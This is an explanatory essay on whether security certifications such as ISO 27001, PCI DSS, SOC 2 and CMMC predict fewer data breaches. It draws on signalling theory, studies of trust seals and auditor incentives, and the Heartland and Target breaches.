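# Whether Security Certifications Predict Fewer Breaches

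## What the certificates attest and what prediction would mean

A security certificate is an assessor's statement that an organization met a named security standard. The four most discussed schemes are ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; PCI DSS, the payment card industry's rules for card data; SOC 2, an American accountants' report on service companies such as cloud providers; and CMMC, the US Defense Department's programme for its contractors. A SOC 2 report is technically an auditor's opinion, not a certificate, but buyers use it as one. Some countries have their own schemes, such as Cyber Essentials in the UK and ISMS-P in South Korea. Customers ask for these documents before they sign a contract, insurers consider them, and some regulators require them. German authorities, for example, require energy providers to submit certificates (Mirtsch, 2023,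 *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*).

All of these readers treat the certificate as a sign of lower risk. They are right if certified organizations suffer breaches (unauthorized access to their data or systems) less often than uncertified ones. Whether certification makes an organization safer is a separate question, since a certificate could reliably identify organizations that were already safer.

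### What each scheme tests

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to run its security. The current edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (October 2022), makes seven clauses compulsory and leaves most of the substance to the organization. The organization decides what the system covers, sets its own criteria for accepting risk, assesses its risks, and picks the controls (specific safeguards, such as two-factor login or prompt patching) it considers necessary. It then compares its choice with a reference list in an annex and writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls with reasons for including them, records whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any control in the annex. Whoever is responsible for a risk has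 to accept the risk that remains after the controls are applied.

The external audit follows an internal one. Mirtsch explains that an external auditor first reviews the documents, then conducts a main audit to check that the organization's activities match the standard. The certificate usually runs for three years, with surveillance audits normally once a year and a recertification audit at the end. Organizations often certify only their IT department or a single data centre. The firm pays for implementation and certification, which together cost most of the 25 certified Portuguese companies in a 2018 survey that Mirtsch cites more than 50,000 euros. The certificate is evidence that a firm identifies its risks and follows a process for dealing with them in the part of its organization it chose to certify, but two firms with the same certificate may run quite different controls.

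PCI DSS starts from the controls. *Victims of Payment Card Breaches Not Fully PCI DSS Compliant* (Kerner, 2017) summarizes it as twelve requirements with hundreds of controls under them. Requirement 2 forbids firms to keep vendors' default credentials, requirement 10 covers tracking and monitoring access, and requirement 11 covers regular testing of systems. The PCI Security Standards Council published the current version, 4.0.1, in June 2024 (*Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, 2024). It was a light revision that neither added nor deleted a requirement (PCI Security Standards Council, *Just Published*), and all of its requirements have been mandatory since 31 March 2025 (Bolton, 2026, *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Requirements*). The council asked for comments on version 4.0.1 in June 2026, so a successor may follow. The same month it issued guidance on compensating controls and on a "customized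 approach" (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*). Both give firms some flexibility by letting them satisfy a requirement by means other than those the standard prescribes.

PCI DSS covers the systems that store, process or transmit card data, and those that could affect their security. Large merchants usually hire an outside assessor, while small ones can usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The card brands and the banks that handle the merchant's payments decide which applies, largely by the number of transactions. Both kinds of assessment are repeated every year. "PCI compliant" can therefore mean that an outsider tested the firm or that the firm assessed itself, and a study that doesn't separate the two measures a mixture of both.

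A SOC 2 report comes from a firm of certified public accountants. The service company's management describes a system and asserts in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable, and the auditor gives an opinion on those assertions. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed SOC 2. Under the standard given in its *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the controls should give "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments and system requirements, judged by the AICPA's trust services criteria. The company is therefore measured in good part against its own stated objectives, as TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* also notes. The criteria date from 2017, with explanatory points revised in 2022. Only security is required in every examination, while availability,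 confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional, as Pierce (2026) explains in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period and includes the auditor's tests and results. The period is at least three months and typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, a secondary source. Both types describe the past and neither expires, so the buyer has to decide when a report is too old to rely on. The examination generally concerns one system or a few, and management may exclude a subcontractor's services, such as hosting, from the description. AICPA restricts the report to readers who know the system and its risks. Its separate SOC for Cybersecurity examination generally covers an organization's whole security programme and suits a general readership. That is probably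 closer to what many people imagine a SOC 2 report to be.

CMMC has three levels, set out in the federal rule *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024). Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. The contractor assesses itself against them every year and must meet all of them. Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 (Revision 2), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's list for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering specifications. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an authorized outside assessor does the assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, including a security operations centre staffed around the clock and penetration tests at least once a year. Government assessors test the added requirements, but only after the contractor has passed Level 2 with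 an outside assessor. At every level, a senior official of the firm must affirm each year that it still complies.

In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have made outside Level 2 assessments a regular condition of contracts (Poireault, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, 2026). But self-assessment remains in force (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 2026), and contractors still obtain outside certificates voluntarily. Brillient (2026), a federal contractor, announced in November that it had earned one with all 110 requirements met and no open items.

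A contractor can qualify for a contract with as many as 22 requirements unmet. The CMMC rule allows a conditional Level 2 status at a score of 80 per cent, or 88 out of 110, if each open item is worth one point (with one exception, for encryption) and none is among six named requirements. The contractor then has 180 days to close the open items. The assessment also excludes or limits testing of some equipment that an intruder could still attack. Machines that could hold the protected information, but are not meant to, need not be separated from those that do hold it. If the contractor has documented these machines well enough, the Level 2 assessor does not test them. If the documentation raises doubts, the assessor may make a limited check, which must not materially add to the length or cost of the assessment. For factory and test equipment, the assessor reviews only the security plan.

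| Scheme and current version | What it tests | Who tests | Who pays | How scope is set | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | A management system, with controls the firm selects from its own risk assessment | Certification body | The firm | The firm draws the boundary | Usually three years, with surveillance audits |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Twelve requirements for card data | Outside assessor for large merchants; often the firm itself for small ones | The firm | Follows the card data | One year |
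| SOC 2 (2017 criteria, revised points of 2022) | Controls behind the company's service commitments; security always, four other categories by choice | Accounting firm | The service company | Management describes the system | No expiry; Type I covers one date, Type II a past period |
| CMMC (rule of 2024) | 15 requirements at Level 1, 110 at Level 2, 24 more at Level 3 | The firm itself (Level 1, some of Level 2), outside assessor (rest of Level 2), government (Level 3) | The contractor, except that government staff assess Level 3 | Follows the government's information; the contractor specifies the assets | One year at Level 1, three years above, with yearly affirmation |

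ISO 27001 and SOC 2 assessors measure a firm largely against aims it set for itself, while PCI DSS and CMMC assessors use a fixed list that somebody else wrote. Only breach data can show whether certification against a fixed list predicts breaches better. It might, if the list contains the controls that stop real attacks. But attackers might mostly get in through whatever the assessor left out, in which case none of the four certifications would predict breaches well.

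### Prediction as a comparison of rates

A certificate predicts fewer breaches if firms that hold it suffer breaches at a lower rate than firms that do not. The invented numbers below describe 10,000 firms over one year, 2,000 of them certified at the start.

| | Breach | No breach | All firms | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 3.0% |
| Not certified | 480 | 7,520 | 8,000 | 6.0% |
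| Total | 540 | 9,460 | 10,000 | 5.4% |

The usual summary is the relative risk, the breach rate of the certified firms divided by that of the others:

(60 / 2,000) ÷ (480 / 8,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.06 = 0.5

A relative risk of 1 would mean that the certificate carries no information about breaches, and a figure above 1 would mean that certified firms suffer them more often. In the example, certified firms suffer breaches half as often as the rest. The base rate, in the bottom row, is 5.4 per cent. An insurer that knows nothing else about an applicant should start with that estimate, then lower it to 3 per cent if the firm is certified or raise it to 6 per cent if it is not. The certificate is useful, but the difference is fairly modest. In a year, 97 in 100 certified firms avoid a breach, compared with 94 in 100 of the rest.

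No single cell of the table is very informative without the others. Sixty certified firms suffered a breach, but we can't tell from that number alone whether the certificate halved the risk, doubled it or had nothing to do with it. Similarly, 89 per cent of the breached firms (480 of 540) had no certificate, but this favours certification less than it seems to, because 80 per cent of all firms had none.

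A stricter test accounts for what an insurer usually already knows about an applicant, such as its size, industry and past claims. If certified and uncertified firms that are alike in these respects have equal breach rates, the certificate predicts breaches only by reflecting what the insurer already knew.

### How selection can imitate protection

Suppose first that all 10,000 firms start with a 6 per cent chance of a breach, and that the work of becoming certified (installing the missing controls, patching faster, training staff) halves that chance. The 2,000 certified firms then have 60 breaches instead of 120, and the other 8,000 have 480. This protective effect produces exactly the figures in the table above.

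Suppose that certification has no effect on breaches, but that some firms are careful and the rest are careless. Careful firms have a 2 per cent chance of a breach, and careless firms have a 7 per cent chance. Half of the careful firms get certified, compared with about 6 per cent of the careless ones.

| | Certified firms | Breaches among them | Uncertified firms | Breaches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
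| Careful (2% risk) | 1,600 | 32 | 1,600 | 32 |
| Careless (7% risk) | 400 | 28 | 6,400 | 448 |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 8,000 | 480 |

The totals are identical. Here the whole difference is a selection effect, because the firms that seek certificates are different in kind from those that don't. Within each row, certified firms fare no better than uncertified ones.

Which story is true hardly matters to a customer choosing between two suppliers, since the certified supplier has a 3 per cent risk in both. The difference is important, however, if the aim is to get more firms certified. If all 10,000 firms obtained the certificate, there would be 300 breaches a year in the first story and 540 in the second, the same as before. In the second story the certificate would also stop predicting breaches, because a document that every firm holds cannot distinguish careful firms from careless ones. A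 government that paid firms to get certified because of the relative risk of 0.5 would then be removing the association it had relied on.

Real cases presumably involve both effects, which may work in different directions. To separate them, researchers have to compare certified firms with equally careful uncertified ones, follow the same firms before and after certification, or find cases where something close to chance decided which firms got certified. The first approach is the most common but also the weakest, because researchers can't observe carefulness directly. They use stand-ins such as size, sector or security spending, and any carefulness these miss shows up in the estimate as apparent protection from certification.

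A firm can implement ISO 27001 without seeking certification, and Mirtsch observes that most studies do not distinguish such firms from certified ones. If the controls provide the protection, these firms are as safe as their certified peers but are counted as uncertified, which lowers that group's breach rate and makes certification look less effective than the controls themselves. A firm that had every control in place before the audit gains no further protection from the certificate.

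### Why the cells are hard to fill

Breaches often go undetected, even by the victim, which the example so far has ignored. Many of the controls in these schemes are meant to detect intruders. PCI DSS requires merchants to monitor access, and Level 3 of CMMC requires contractors to hunt for threats that got past their other defences. Certified firms may therefore find a larger share of their own breaches. Suppose the table above gives the true number of breaches, and certified firms detect 80 per cent of theirs while the others detect 40 per cent. The records would then show 48 breaches among 2,000 certified firms and 192 among 8,000 uncertified ones, which is 2.4 per cent in both groups. The certificate would appear to have no predictive value, even though certified firms had half the risk of a breach.

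Firms also keep quiet about breaches they do detect. Many disclosure laws concern personal data, so the theft of designs or source code can stay private. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. A firm whose certificate wins it contracts has a motive to hide a breach, but those contracts may require it to notify its customers. Uncertified firms are often smaller, and a small firm's breach is less likely to make the news, so a study that collects its cases from press reports is likely to miss more of them.

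Firm size can also distort the comparison. In an analysis of 2,664 firms that mention ISO 27001 on their websites, which Mirtsch summarizes, the certified firms tended to be larger and were most likely to provide information and communication services. Such firms have more to steal, more staff to deceive and more machines to attack. If they would face a 12 per cent risk of a breach without certification, while other firms face 6 per cent, and the work behind the certificate halves their risk, both groups end up at 6 per cent. The relative risk is then 1, because the selection effect has hidden a large protective effect.

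The order of events can also distort the comparison. Some firms buy a certificate because they have just had a breach and need to reassure their customers. If 30 of the 480 breached uncertified firms do so before a researcher checks, at the end of the year, who is certified, the researcher counts 90 breaches among 2,030 certified firms and 450 among 7,970 others, and the relative risk rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. The opposite error makes certification look more effective. If 30 of the 60 breached certified firms lose their status after the breach, the same year-end check gives a relative risk of about 0.24. This can happen under CMMC, where the Defense Department may send in its own assessors, whose findings override any status the contractor already held. Researchers can avoid both errors by recording whether the firm held a valid certificate on the day the intruder got in, but this requires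 two dates that are frequently missing.

Scope also complicates how breaches are counted. If a company has certified only its data centre and an attacker steals records from its marketing department, the breach counts as one at a certified company when the question is whether customers should trust such companies, but not when the question is whether the certified controls work. Either choice is defensible, but results from two studies that use different counting rules will not agree.

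Finally, breaches are rare enough that chance can make certification look protective in a small study. If certification had no connection with risk and certified firms had the same 6 per cent breach rate as everyone else, the expected number of breaches among 100 certified firms would be six. But a researcher who followed 100 such firms would see three or fewer about one time in seven, by chance alone.

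## Who seeks a certificate and who pays the auditor

A certificate can predict fewer breaches without improving security if careful firms seek it more often than careless ones. Economists' standard account of when this happens comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), which examines how an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability might infer it from education. In Spence's example, schooling has no effect on productivity, yet it can reveal productivity if able people need less effort and money overall to acquire it. If everyone needed the same effort and money, everyone would acquire the same amount of schooling, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

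In Spence's model, able workers produce 2 and the others produce 1. A level of education y costs an able worker y/2 and a less able one y. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold y* and 1 to everybody else. Less able workers choose not to reach the threshold if 2 − y* is less than 1, and able workers choose to reach it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Education therefore separates the two groups if the threshold is between 1 and 2.

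### When a certificate separates firms

The same reasoning applies to security certificates. Let B be what a firm gains by holding one, mainly through contracts it would otherwise lose. The certificate separates secure firms from insecure ones if

secure firm's cost of passing < B < insecure firm's cost of passing

Suppose a secure firm can pass for $200,000, including the assessor's fee and the paperwork. An insecure firm needs $600,000 because it must also install the controls it lacks or hide that they are missing. If the benefit of certification, B, is $400,000, the secure firm gains $200,000 and the insecure firm would lose $200,000. Only secure firms apply, so a customer can identify them by asking for the certificate.

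If a government pays $250,000 to every firm that obtains the certificate, the insecure firm's cost falls to $350,000, which is less than B, so it applies too. The secure firm, which would have applied anyway, receives $50,000 more than it spends. Both kinds of firm are now certified, so besides costing the government money, the subsidy stops the certificate from predicting breaches. Separation fails once the subsidy exceeds the gap between B and the insecure firm's cost, which is $200,000 here.

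The loss of prediction matters less if the insecure firm's $600,000 buys controls that work, because breaches then fall. If the money buys only documents that satisfy an assessor, breaches continue at the old rate and customers have lost a useful signal.

The example also assumes that B is fixed, which is realistic when a law or a contract requires the certificate. If B comes from customers' trust, it should fall once they notice that certified suppliers have as many breaches as other suppliers, and some insecure firms will then stop applying. Spence's equilibrium relies on similar feedback, because the employer in his model learns how productive workers are after hiring them and adjusts the wage offers. But customers don't learn about intrusions that go undetected, so a certificate can stay valuable to the firms that display it long after it has stopped being informative.

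For a certificate to signal good security, passing the audit also has to cost less for firms with better security. Spence points out that the cost of a signal may fall with one ability but not another. A large company with a compliance department may pass at lower cost than a small company with better security, in which case the certificate mostly identifies companies with compliance departments.

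### Trust seals on websites

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether a popular certificate separated good firms from bad ones. The private certifiers TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals that websites showed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited websites, according to a large American internet provider, and checked which were on the certifiers' member lists.

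He identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address into each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed programs from each site on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups, attacks on the visitor's browser and links to bad sites.

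| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Rate with the seal | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were about 2.2 times as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Busy or complicated sites might be more likely both to seek seals and to fail automated tests, so Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain, and separately compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, though less strongly among these more complex sites.

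The favourable figure for BBBOnLine is much less certain. At the general rate of 2.5 per cent, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy. The actual number was three, but the difference could be luck, and it was not statistically significant in any of Edelman's comparisons. For complex sites, his table gives BBBOnLine a negative coefficient, which contradicts his text, but that isn't significant either. The safest reading is that BBBOnLine's members showed no clear sign of TRUSTe's problem.

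The two certifiers' rules are a likely reason. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and did not limit adware or how much email a site could send. BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and compliance with about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices. An untrustworthy site could probably get TRUSTe's seal almost as easily as a trustworthy one. It may also have gained more from the seal, since a well-known and honest site has less need to rely on a certifier's reputation. If the benefit, B, is larger for bad firms and they can get certified about as easily as good ones, the certificate can predict more trouble.

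BBBOnLine's stricter reviews were slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. It reported only 631 certificates and closed the privacy programme to new applicants after Edelman had drafted his paper. It examined the roughly 50,000 members of its separate reliability seal less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy members.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 28 members of January 1998, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members of January 2006 were untrustworthy. He applied recent test results to the old lists, so he would have misjudged any site whose practices had changed. He suggests that users learn slowly. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe and gave its seal a good name, and later applicants could profit from that name until users learned that the membership had changed.

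TRUSTe disputed the study in a blog post. It said SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme errs towards trusting them. Of the four sites Edelman had named, TRUSTe said two had left the programme and a third was on its customer list by mistake.

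The complaint about SiteAdvisor is partly fair. A site could send each user hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so Edelman's result doesn't prove that TRUSTe failed to apply them. But he was testing whether the seal predicted the things users care about, and SiteAdvisor's tests are more relevant to that than TRUSTe's rules. Separate evidence about enforcement comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out reviews in a majority of cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

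A more serious objection here is that Edelman studied privacy seals rather than security audits. Spam and spyware are harms a site does to its own visitors, not breaches by an intruder. The study shows that certification can attract untrustworthy firms, but it does not estimate how often security certification does so.

*Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten companies that scan websites for vulnerabilities and sell a security seal to those that pass, for between $84 and $2,388 a year. The researchers found 8,302 websites with such seals and matched 2,238 to unsealed sites of the same category and nearly the same popularity. The sealed sites were no more likely to follow good practice, such as protecting login cookies from malicious scripts. With the owners' permission, the researchers also tried to break into nine sealed sites, and found that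 a moderately motivated attacker could discover serious vulnerabilities in most of them in less than a working day.

Van Goethem and colleagues tested the scans on a web shop they had built with known vulnerabilities, and the best scanner found fewer than half of them. An insecure site could therefore pass without fixing much, so a seal would cost it about as much as it costs a secure site. The study is limited as evidence about ISO 27001 or SOC 2 because the researchers measured practices and vulnerabilities, not breaches, and because the seals relied almost entirely on automated scans from outside, whereas an auditor can read documents and question staff.

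### Auditors who depend on their clients

Firms normally choose and pay their own outside assessors. An assessor who fails a client risks losing next year's fee, and may lose other clients who hear about it. If the assessor passes an insecure client instead, they collect the fee now, while the breach may come years later or never become public. The temptation to pass insecure clients grows if firms shop around. A client who only wants the certificate has no reason to pay for thorough testing, which is expensive. Edelman notes in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers get paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for rejecting an applicant.

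In the signalling example, a lenient assessor has the same effect as a subsidy. If the assessor lets the insecure firm pass for $300,000 instead of $600,000, the firm's cost falls below the $400,000 benefit, so both kinds of firm certify. Spence's model takes the cost of the signal as given, but *Signaling Design* (2025) extends it to profit-seeking schools that choose their fees and how closely they examine candidates. Certifiers of firms face much the same choice.

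Assessors also have reasons to be strict. An assessor whose clients keep suffering breaches may lose its reputation, and then lose clients who want a certificate their customers will trust. Accreditation bodies can withdraw an assessor's right to practise. Other industries provide better evidence on whether these reasons outweigh the incentives to be lenient.

Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and also when the individual auditor had been to the factory before. Both patterns fit the idea that auditors go easy on clients they depend on or know. However, suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed what the same auditor found last time. Ruling out such explanations requires an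 experiment that randomly assigns how auditors are hired and paid.

### The pollution audits of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors for false reports.

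Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four parts:

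- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

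The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat readings at a sample of these plants too, so they could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, the backchecks found about 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors reported about 85 per cent. If the backchecks were right, at least a third of the auditors' passing results were false. The auditors also favoured results just under the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings.

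The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to roughly 5. Some false reports remained, since auditors' readings for soot and dust still clustered below the limit more than the backcheck readings did. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random and paid centrally. The improvement therefore came from auditors changing their behaviour rather than from more honest auditors joining.

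The plants themselves changed less. When engineers measured emissions again about six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which remained above the limit. These plants had the most reason to fear the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times.

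The estimate for emissions is also less robust than the one for false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of all readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, partly because those plants had records of violations.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing results.

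### What carries over to security audits

Much of the Gujarat system could work for security certificates. A second assessor who visits soon after the first can check whether a company has closed the accounts of former staff, patched its servers and turned on two-factor login, and will mostly see what the first assessor saw. Short notice matters because a company can tidy up before a scheduled audit as easily as a plant can run its filters for a day. If the Defense Department sent its own assessors to a random fifth of CMMC-certified contractors each year, it could estimate how many certificates were false.

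Some adjustments would be necessary. Judging whether a risk assessment is adequate is more subjective than measuring waste water, so two honest assessors may disagree. Assessors also need time to learn a large company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in complex settings such as financial audits. Even a randomly assigned assessor would still examine only the scope that the firm had chosen.

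The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to security audits. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all already agreed that the reports were unreliable, so there was a lot of room for improvement. If security assessors are more honest than those auditors were, changing how they are paid would achieve less. The plants' response also depended on the regulator's ability to cut off their electricity. A firm that fails a voluntary security audit may lose some business, but its customers might never learn of the failure. When a site failed to fix a vulnerability in time, most of the seal companies that Van Goethem and colleagues studied made the seal invisible, so visitors couldn't distinguish the site from one that had never had a seal.

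The biggest difference is that the Gujarat auditors measured the harm itself, emissions that anyone with the right equipment could measure again, while security assessors measure controls meant to prevent harm. Checking the controls again can expose a dishonest assessor, but it cannot show whether the controls stop attackers. An unannounced penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, comes closer to a second emissions reading, though it measures resistance only to those specialists and the methods they were allowed to use. Many real intrusions go undetected, so no survey at the end of a security experiment could count them all.

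This makes a reform harder to judge. Auditors under the new system in Gujarat reported more pollution than auditors under the old one, even though the plants were emitting less. Anyone who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had increased pollution. A security reform that led firms to monitor their systems honestly could likewise raise the number of recorded breaches while the true number fell, and there would be no independent measurement to correct the mistake.

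## Major breaches at certified firms

When a breach at a certified firm becomes public, investigators can often identify the weaknesses the attackers used. They can then ask why certification had not removed them. There are four possible answers, and each points to a different remedy:

- The system was out of scope, so nobody assessed it. The remedy is a wider scope.
- A control lapsed after the assessment. It worked when the assessor looked and failed later, which more frequent checks might catch.
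- The assessor missed a fault. The standard required the control, but it was already missing or broken on the day of the assessment. Better or more independent assessors would help, as they did in Gujarat.
- The standard did not require the missing control. Even a perfect assessor would have passed the firm, so the standard itself has to change.

A large breach usually depends on several faults, which can be of different types. Classifying them properly requires the certificate's scope and the assessor's report, which firms rarely publish, so some of the classifications below are only the most likely reading.

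### Heartland

Heartland Payment Systems was the sixth-largest processor of card payments for merchants in the United States. It announced on 20 January 2009 that intruders had broken in, according to the trade publication Electronic Payments International. The breach potentially exposed more than 100 million cards.

Heartland held a PCI DSS certificate when the theft began. The company dated the certificate to April 2008 in a statement that Dissent (2009) reproduced on the blog DataBreaches.Net in *Statement from Heartland Payment Systems*. In a longer statement, quoted in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), Heartland said that it had also passed in each of the previous five years, that the intrusion into its payment system began in May 2008, and that nothing significant had changed in the system since April.

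Federal prosecutors later charged that the attackers had entered Heartland's corporate network in December 2007 and then planted malware on the payment system. They allegedly got in by SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form that fails to screen them out. If the charges are right, the attackers were already inside the network when the assessor approved Heartland. Either the assessor missed the weakness, or the assessment did not cover the part of the network where the attackers started.

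Visa's list of service providers with validated compliance marked Heartland as under review on 11 February 2009 and omitted it on 12 March, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009). Visa let Heartland keep processing cards under strict risk controls and said it would put the company on probation for two years after recertification. *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List of PCI DSS Validated Service* (Dissent, 2009) reports that Heartland soon passed its annual assessment and was due back on the list on 4 May.

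Heartland was off the list only briefly, but the breach was expensive. In January 2010 it agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010). MasterCard also fined Heartland for allegedly failing to take the right action after discovering the breach. Heartland called the fine illegal, Electronic Payments International reported.

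Much the same happened to a second processor, RBS WorldPay. It received its certificate in June 2008, and a breach that November exposed the data of up to 1.5 million cardholders. Visa removed it from its list along with Heartland, then restored it after it passed an assessment in early May. It too said that it had made no material changes to its systems that would have undermined the certificate.

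### Compliance redefined after the event

Visa said it removed the two processors because of "compromise event findings", according to IT Pro's *Visa says RBS Worldpay and Heartland not PCI compliant*. Visa also maintained that no investigation had yet found a breached company compliant at the time of its breach. Some people in the payments industry suspected that Visa had reacted to the breaches without considering compliance itself, according to The Green Sheet, a trade magazine. One critic, the president of a security software company, pointed out that nobody had publicly proven negligence.

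Visa may have been right about the facts. An investigator who knows how the attackers got in can find violations much more easily than the assessor could. But with hundreds of controls to check, an equally determined investigator would probably also find violations at many firms that had not been breached. Unless someone examines those firms too, a violation at a breached firm is weak evidence that compliance would have prevented the breach.

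Heartland was a certified company that suffered a breach, whether or not it complied with the standard. If Heartland is right that nothing significant changed between April and May 2008, it complied in both months or in neither. If it complied in both, Visa had no grounds to call it noncompliant. If it complied in neither, the April certificate was wrong from the start, and a test of what certificates are worth has to count such errors.

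People use "compliant" in two senses. *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches* (Weiss, 2015) reports both from one press event. Verizon said that no firm breached in 2014 had been compliant at the time. The retail analyst Greg Buzek said that breached companies often held letters, issued shortly before the attack, that declared them compliant. These statements can both be true, because Verizon was describing what forensic investigators concluded after the breaches, while Buzek meant what the companies could show their customers beforehand.

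Only the second sense is useful to a customer or insurer, who has to decide before any breach happens. The first sense can also make a certificate look perfect regardless of its real value. In the first section's example, the relative risk fell from 0.5 to about 0.24 when half of the 60 breached certified firms lost their certification afterwards. If all 60 lose it, the relative risk is zero, and it would still be zero if 600 certified firms had been breached and all of them had lost it.

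### Target

Attackers began stealing card numbers from the stores of Target, the American retail chain, only about two months after the company was certified under PCI DSS. Target told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that the security company Trustwave had certified it on 20 September 2013. In November and December the attackers took some 40 million card numbers. They also stole names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million customers, according to *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014), a report by the US Congress's research service. By April 2014 the breach had cost Target $61 million.

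The attackers appear to have entered Target's network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon to probe the network for weaknesses. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site that obtained an internal report on the investigation, Verizon found that an attacker inside the network could take control of every cash register in every store.

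A large company is unlikely to have rebuilt its network between September and November, so this weakness was probably there when Trustwave certified Target. It is harder to say whether Trustwave should have failed Target because of it. PCI DSS recommended, but did not require, that firms separate their card systems from the rest of the network. A firm that left them connected had to apply the standard's controls to the whole network instead. So either the standard permitted this weakness, or Trustwave missed faults in the controls that were supposed to compensate for it.

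The Senate Commerce Committee concluded in March 2014 that Target had missed opportunities to prevent the breach. In a third type of failure, Target's staff apparently did not act on automated warnings from the company's own security software. An assessor can check in September that a company has such software and a procedure for responding to it, but would find it much harder to check that somebody will respond to a particular warning in the busiest shopping weeks of the year.

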